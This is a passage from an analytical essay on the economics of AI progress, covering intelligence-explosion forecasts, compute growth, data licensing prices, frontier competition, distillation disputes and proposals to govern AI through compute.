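The results are therefore more compatible than they look. Chan and colleagues accept that today's productivity gains are below the threshold, but expect that newer systems are approaching it. Their much faster forecast applies only if AI can take over the remaining human work. They cite tentative extrapolations in which AI completes months-long research projects by mid-2028.

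Forecasters have disagreed about the timing. A METR study from August 2025, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, collected estimates of the chance that effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median was 20% among experts and 8% among people with strong forecasting records. In May 2026, Anthropic's Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

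The calculations for the two newer models leave out experimental compute, an omission that could matter more than their disagreement about automation. Chan and colleagues say the limited evidence suggests that software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs. More efficient algorithms would not remove the problem by themselves, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion.

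### If compute grows more slowly

These models predict what would happen if compute stopped growing, but their estimates come from years in which training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. Some algorithms, such as the transformer, the design behind most current language models, save a lot of compute only in very large models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an analysis by Gundlach and others of a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency from 2012 to 2023, of which only a factor of about 2.6 did not depend on scale. If future efficiency grew only at the rate of the part that did not depend on scale, the efficiency return would fall from 1.07 to about 0.1, far too low for acceleration. That is an extreme case, since developers would still have today's large computers, but it shows why Chan and colleagues expect the return to be lower when compute grows slowly.

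Automation would slow as well. *Efficiency vs Capability* attributes 46% of the growth in METR's time horizon to software and the rest to compute. If compute stopped growing and software improved at the same rate, the horizon would double every 285 days instead of every 131. The doubling time would be even longer if software progress requires larger experiments.

Slower growth in compute would make the stock of text last longer but delay the most compute-intensive ways of replacing it. Suppose datasets follow the historical trend to 58 trillion tokens in 2026 and compute then only doubles each year. By the square-root rule, demand for text would grow 1.4 times a year. A stock of 400 trillion tokens would last until about 2032 instead of 2028, because models would be improving more slowly. But compute would take more than nine years after 2028, instead of four, to reach the level needed for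 the five-model ensemble.

Electricity, chip production and the cost of capital could all slow the growth of compute. Local opposition already has some effect. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that at least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026. But more capable models can bring in revenue that pays for more chips. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, although investors still finance most of their spending.

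AI labour can speed up research considerably even if it never makes progress self-sustaining. With a product of 0.6, a 1% improvement that comes from outside the loop eventually becomes

1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + … = 2.5%

because each round of better algorithms helps to produce a smaller next round. More compute and more researchers would keep supplying such improvements, and AI would amplify them. If both stopped growing and the product stayed at 0.6, the rounds would shrink and progress would gradually slow.

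## Which actors can make progress

When computation replaces data and labour, organisations that can pay for computation gain, and those that own data or employ specialists lose some of their advantage. Hwang argued in 2018 that the cost of training data and the small number of people able to design learning systems kept newcomers out of machine learning. He expected simulation, self-play and automated design to lower both barriers, but mostly to benefit companies that already had a lot of computing power, such as Google and Facebook.

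### Hwang's predictions

Hwang expected owners of data to lose some of their advantage. A company's large historical records from farm machinery, for example, would give it less of an advantage once a rival could simulate the machines. Robotics has moved in this direction. Nvidia has used simulated movements to train humanoid robots. But those movements were variations on human demonstrations, and companies such as Surge and Scale AI do good business selling data that people produce to order. So far, the prediction fits owners of old records better than it fits companies that can produce new data.

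He also expected companies with plenty of compute to enter industries where they had no data, or at least to get better terms from the companies that had it. Google DeepMind, for example, has gone from board games to mathematical proofs and circuit design. But the four best models on *TasteVal* came from Anthropic and OpenAI. Hwang mentioned neither as a likely winner (Anthropic did not yet exist), and both have rented most of their compute from larger companies. Those larger companies still profit, since Microsoft, Amazon and Google have invested in one or both of them.

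Automated design could in theory have helped companies that had data but no AI experts. Hwang thought it would mostly help those that already employed experts, because using it well took skill. AlphaEvolve is evidence for his view, since specialists spent months finding scoring rules that led it to valid solutions. Research agents fit his view less well, because anyone can rent one, and on *TasteVal* an average run with the best model cost far less than one with a human expert. Experts probably still gain more from an agent than beginners do, since someone has to choose a worthwhile problem and notice when the answer is wrong. But a small company can now rent an agent to do some of the skilled work it used to have to hire people for.

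More broadly, Hwang expected other industries to come to rely on a few technology companies that sold AI as a service, and this has happened.

### Frontier firms and their capital

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta own much of the computing capacity that AI developers use. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts their combined capital spending at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They plan to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion over the whole year, of which Amazon expects to spend $220 billion. Microsoft cut its planned spending by $5 billion, but only because suppliers delivered capacity late.

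Even these companies can no longer pay for all of it from their current income. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* reports, citing the Financial Times, that Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left after investment in the third quarter of 2025 and were $45.2 billion short a year later. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that the four companies and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in nine months, and that Bank of America expects capital spending of up to $1.163 trillion in 2027.

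These totals overstate what goes into AI progress, because they include capacity for serving customers and for ordinary cloud computing. The owners also rent much of this capacity to other companies, and a company with enough money can compete with the owner it rents from, as Anthropic does with Google. But renting at this scale is expensive. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost nearly $10 billion in a single quarter. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) identifies unequal access to compute as a main reason why some companies, universities and countries do so much more AI research than others.

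### xAI and the purchase of a place at the frontier

xAI is the clearest test of whether a newcomer can buy its way in. Elon Musk founded the company in 2023, when OpenAI and DeepMind had been working for years. In 2024 it built Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and says it had 100,000 GPUs running there after 122 days. Its Grok 3 model, released in February 2025, scored about as well as the leading models of the time on several benchmarks. It had taken xAI less than two years to get there.

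Besides compute, xAI had a founding team that included researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI and Google, and it could train on posts from Musk's social network X. It also employed around 1,500 annotators, according to Business Insider, before laying off about 500 of them in September 2025. At the same time, xAI said it would hire far more specialists to teach its models. So xAI shows that a company with money and chips can assemble data and staff quickly, but not that chips make them unnecessary.

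Few others could repeat what xAI did. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, planned to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in its Colossus data centres in 2027, according to Finance.ua. The 2027 figure is higher than Amazon's entire capital budget for 2026, and a plan that large may well change. Even if it does, a newcomer in 2027 would need far more money than xAI did in 2023.

### Owners of text and other data

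Licensing deals roughly indicate what data is worth to a developer. Everything-PR (2026) lists more than 40 deals between publishers and AI companies. The largest is between News Corp and OpenAI, with OpenAI reportedly paying over $250 million across five years. Google reportedly pays Reddit about $60 million a year. Quartz (2026) puts Amazon's deal with the New York Times at $20 million to $25 million a year, and Axios' *NYT reaches AI licensing deal with Amazon* (2025) confirms that the deal covers training. Most of these prices come from press reports, not from both parties.

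These sums are useful to a newspaper but very small for an AI developer. OpenAI pays News Corp $50 million a year, about 0.25% of what OpenAI spent on R&D in 2025. Reddit earns little from licensing compared with advertising. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $895 million (*Reddit-Aktie bricht ein*, 2026), of which $847 million came from advertising (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*). The remaining $48 million, or 5%, came from data licences and everything else.

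Substitution helps to explain the low prices. A publisher can charge a developer no more than it would cost the developer to do without the publisher's text. If an archive makes up 1% of the training text, the developer can leave it out and repeat 1% of the remaining text once, which Muennighoff and colleagues found to be almost as good. But repetition cannot supply future news or facts that appear nowhere else. Mediaweek's *Meta to pay News Corp up to US$50m a year* (2026) reports that Meta's deal covers both training and looking up articles to answer users' questions, so part of the fee pays for new information.

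Publishers also bargain separately with a few very large buyers. In the Reuters Institute's *When it comes to AI companies, publishers have been picking one of two options*, an interviewee from the news industry calls those buyers "a handful of players with endless resources". According to the article, OpenAI seems to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher, which leaves the others with little to negotiate over.

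Copyright claims have produced much more money in one case. ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reported that a judge approved Anthropic's settlement with a group of authors and publishers in July. The settlement covers more than 482,000 books at up to $3,000 each, according to NDTV's *Why Authors And Publishers Are Fighting Over Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Payout*. Anthropic spends $1.5 billion on compute and infrastructure in about two weeks.

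The settlement is a poor guide to the price of training data, because Anthropic paid for having pirated the books. The law firm Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026) explains that the court had already ruled that training on books was fair use, a legal exception to copyright, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Buying all 482,000 books at $20 a copy would have cost Anthropic less than $10 million. If other courts agree, authors will have little power to charge AI developers more than the price of one copy for training on a book.

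Data owners may not agree. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead* lists pending claims by music publishers, Canadian authors and news publishers. Reddit's lawsuit against Anthropic now rests on contract and unfair competition, which may suit a website better than copyright does. Owners can also restrict access. Reddit plans to put most of its content behind a login, partly to protect its data, and will begin testing this outside the United States. Reddit could lose casual readers, and developers would keep the copies they already have.

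Text data is unusually easy to replace because so much similar text exists. A hospital's patient records or a manufacturer's sensor readings have fewer substitutes, and their owners never put them on the public web. Those owners should be in a stronger position than a newspaper, except where a good simulator exists.

### Universities

*Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. Industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models that year. Epoch AI, which tracks these models, found none from a university.

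Four GPUs are enough for some of the methods that save data or labour. The times in the table are either estimates for four H100s running at 25% of their peak speed or reported GPU-hours divided by four. Many university GPUs are slower than H100s.

| Work | Compute | Time on four GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues' 300-million-parameter model, 16 epochs | 5.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1.6 hours |
| Training 150 methods proposed by Chen and colleagues' agents | 75 GPU-hours | 19 hours |
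| Kim and colleagues' ensemble of five larger models | 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.5 days |
| Rephrasing 85 billion tokens of web text | 25,000 GPU-hours | 8.6 months |
| Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero | 100,000 GPU-hours | 2.9 years |

A university can therefore invent ways to save data and use them on small datasets, such as Basque text or a collection of historical documents. It usually cannot check whether they work at the scale of a commercial model, which is a serious limitation because small runs can be misleading, as Khatri and colleagues found.

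More compute does not guarantee more influential research. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that institutions with more computing power (measured in operations per second) tended to publish more papers and receive more citations, while the number of GPUs alone was a weak predictor. Some groups with little compute still wrote highly cited papers. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) also found that more compute did not guarantee greater influence for papers at leading language-processing conferences. However, citations can overstate universities' contribution to AI progress, since a paper on evaluation can be very influential without making any model better.

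Governments have tried to narrow the gap. The pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, an American programme that gives researchers access to computing, supported about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. Access to national computing resources has also been uneven among universities. From 2014 to 2023, before the pilot, researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up about 71% of users and used roughly three quarters of the computing time.

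### Countries with few chips

American export rules bar companies from selling the most advanced AI chips to Chinese firms. As LaC News24 points out, the rules do not stop those firms from using such chips remotely. A Chinese developer can rent a data centre abroad unless the owner or a government prevents it.

The elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, σ, determines how much a country with good researchers can do without many chips. In Whitfill and Wu's formula with equal weights, a country with half as much research compute as its rival could match the rival's research output with twice as many researchers if σ is 1, or 2.6 times as many if σ is 0.71. With a tenth of the compute, it would need ten times as many researchers if σ is 1, and no number of researchers would be enough if σ is 0.71.

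DeepSeek is often cited as evidence that ingenuity can make up for a shortage of compute. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about a tenth of the compute of comparable models and matched or beat Meta's Llama 3 405B. Part of the difference came from Meta's choice of a simpler design that uses every parameter for every token. DeepSeek could also learn from years of published research, so its success is weaker evidence about what a country could do if it had to make every discovery itself.

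CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also favoured ingenuity over spending in an older analysis. It estimated that raising a computing budget from $10 million to $100 million would increase the share of programming problems a model solved from about 65% to 75%, and that a trillion dollars would bring it only to 90%. People had already beaten those scores by using existing models more cleverly. CSET also saw early signs that growth in training compute was slowing, but for frontier language models it has since continued at about fivefold a year, so companies that could afford to pursue both ingenuity and scale evidently still did.

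Public computing programmes help a country's researchers more than they change its rank in AI. The *International AI Safety Report* expects such programmes to improve access but considers them unlikely to do much about the divide in AI research. Even a government that spent $1 billion a year on research computing would spend a small fraction of what one leading developer does. The spending could still be worthwhile if the aim is to train students, test commercial models or build systems for languages that companies neglect.

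### How followers catch up

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give a simple account of why followers catch up and leaders can stay ahead at the same time. They write a model's performance as

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

where f_h converts dollars into computation and f_a converts computation into performance. Cheaper chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a. The "access effect" is that a given level of performance then costs less. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The "performance effect" is that a given budget buys better performance, which helps the developer with the largest budget as well.

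The size of the delay follows from how fast costs fall. Suppose a leader spends k times as much on training as a follower, and the effective compute that the follower can afford grows by a factor of g each year. The follower reaches the leader's present level after

delay = ln k / ln g

years. Algorithms that need a third as much compute each year, combined with chips that deliver 49% more per dollar, give a g of about 4.5.

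| Leader's budget compared with follower's | Delay if the follower's budget stays the same | Delay if it doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.5 years | 1.1 years |
| 100 times | 3.1 years | 2.1 years |
| 1,000 times | 4.6 years | 3.2 years |

The leader will have a better system by then, unless further improvement is not useful. Pilz and colleagues give the example of handwritten digit recognition, where programs reached 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. Once the best system is good enough, the access effect continues but the performance effect adds little, so followers catch up. In share trading or a lawsuit, by contrast, the actor with a slightly better model may win nearly everything.

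The table assumes that both sides have the same algorithms, but leading developers now publish much less about their methods than they did in 2019, which lengthens the delay. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, shorten it a great deal because a follower can start from a model that someone else has already trained.

Measured lags between the best closed models and the best open-weight models have been short. Epoch AI put the lag at roughly a year in late 2024 and, using its capabilities index, at about three months on average in October 2025. By the formula above, a three-month lag would mean the leader spends only about 1.5 times as much. The developers of open models probably have less money than that implies and make up for it by copying published methods and training on stronger models' outputs. Their models may also do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use. Tom's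 Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) described Moonshot's Kimi K3 as not quite as capable as the frontier models but far cheaper.

### Disputes over distillation

Distillation lets a follower benefit from compute and human work that a competitor paid for. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is about three times the number of answers R1-Zero generated during its reinforcement learning. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion tokens, which is far too few to replace pre-training but a large amount for later stages.

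In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA accused China-based companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*. Anthropic said it had by then disrupted further campaigns from seven Chinese laboratories. China called the accusations unfounded and described distillation as common practice. According to Tom's Hardware, it also threatened countermeasures if the United States used the accusations to hold back Chinese developers.

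Distillation is common. Anthropic calls it a legitimate method when a developer uses its own models, and the American company Thinking Machines has used outputs from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The dispute is about permission, false accounts and stolen credentials. Distillation without permission is hard to stop because developers can buy records of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts.

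Nobody has shown how much of Chinese models' performance comes from distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure this. The accusers include competitors who would gain from restrictions, and we cannot infer from the number of exchanges how much they improved any model.

Epoch AI argues that distillation mostly produces an access effect, since it helps others reach a level that somebody has already reached. DeepSeek's changes to the design of V3 should produce a performance effect too, because they also help very large models. A leader can therefore use DeepSeek's papers to extend its lead. Cutting off a follower's access to stronger models would slow it sharply if most of its progress came from distillation, but much less if most came from its own research.

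### Whether substitution concentrates progress

One argument is that substitution concentrates progress in a few companies, because it replaces data and labour, which many people have, with computation, which is expensive and which sellers can refuse to supply. The opposite argument is that substitution spreads progress, because anyone with money can rent a GPU, but no one could rent Google's search records or DeepMind's research team.

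The case that substitution lets more actors make progress is strong for anything short of the frontier. A developer today can download a good model, rent GPUs for a week, generate training data and use an AI agent to run the experiments, all without a large archive or staff. The licensing deals and the price of a *TasteVal* run show that data and expertise have also become easier to buy than the argument assumes. That helps newcomers, but it weakens the claim that compute is special because it can be rented.

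The evidence mostly suggests that frontier AI development is concentrated among a few developers. Universities have the talent but produce almost none of the notable models. xAI and Anthropic did reach the frontier, but both needed billions of dollars, and the cost of doing so has risen since. Renting chips doesn't help developers who can't afford the rent, which rose for many chips in 2026.

More efficient methods have not reversed this so far. Epoch AI notes that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms improved quickly, because better algorithms made larger models more worthwhile. It also describes how this could end. American spending on computers grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000, then fell back once most customers had what they needed. If AI models also came to meet most customers' needs, leaders would have less reason to outspend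 everyone else, and followers would close the gap.

Some engineers hope to avoid the cost of large data centres. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) proposes dividing training into pieces that consumer hardware can handle, so that a network of small participants could train a capable model together. This would spread access more than renting does, but nobody has yet trained a frontier model this way.

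### Governing AI through compute

If building the most capable models depends on access to compute, governments can influence AI by controlling compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is easier to control than the other inputs. People can copy and share data, algorithms and trained models as files. A large cluster of chips uses a lot of electricity and is hard to hide. Sellers can refuse to deliver chips, and inspectors can count them. A few companies also dominate several steps in making the chips.

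They describe three uses for this control. Governments could find out who is training large models, for example by requiring cloud companies to report big customers. They could direct compute towards particular users, as public programmes for universities do. They could enforce rules, perhaps through chips that work in large groups only with permission. Some of these ideas need much more research, and the contributors disagree about which would be desirable.

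Substitution makes this approach more effective when it increases the compute a developer needs. A developer that trains ensembles or runs a model on millions of practice problems needs more chips and becomes easier to find. Distillation makes the approach less effective, because a developer can get a similar model with much less compute of its own. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation among the ways to stay below a legal limit on training compute, along with fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1% as much compute as pre-training.

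Better algorithms weaken any fixed limit on compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, and warns that control through compute would become infeasible if a single consumer GPU could train a dangerous model. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today and a consumer GPU can perform about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year. The requirement would fall to what one GPU can do in a year after about 9 years at a factor of 3, or two and a half years at a factor of 60. Both estimates could be too short, since much of the past improvement came from algorithms that save compute only in very large models.

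Training compute may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a model below the limit could become as capable as one above it if users let it compute longer on each task, though so far many techniques for doing this stop helping after a point. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who calls fixed limits "shortsighted" because the link between compute and risk is so uncertain.

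Sastry and colleagues accept several of these objections and add others. Specialised models, possibly including some biological design tools, can be dangerous with very little compute. Monitoring could expose private or commercial information, and whoever controls the chips would gain a lot of power. They recommend leaving small-scale computing alone and reviewing the rules regularly.

The model of access and performance effects suggests a more limited role for such controls. The largest spenders usually reach a dangerous capability first, so watching a few companies gives governments some warning. The time available to prepare defences is the delay before others can reproduce the capability. Based on the table above, that delay might be one to five years for a follower that has to train its own model. There is no delay if the leader releases its model's parameters or someone steals them.

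Hardware controls may also prompt research that makes them less effective over time. Hwang expected worries about access to hardware to encourage research into methods that need less of it, such as learning from very few examples or reusing what a model has learned on another task. A country that cannot buy enough chips has a strong reason to fund that work.
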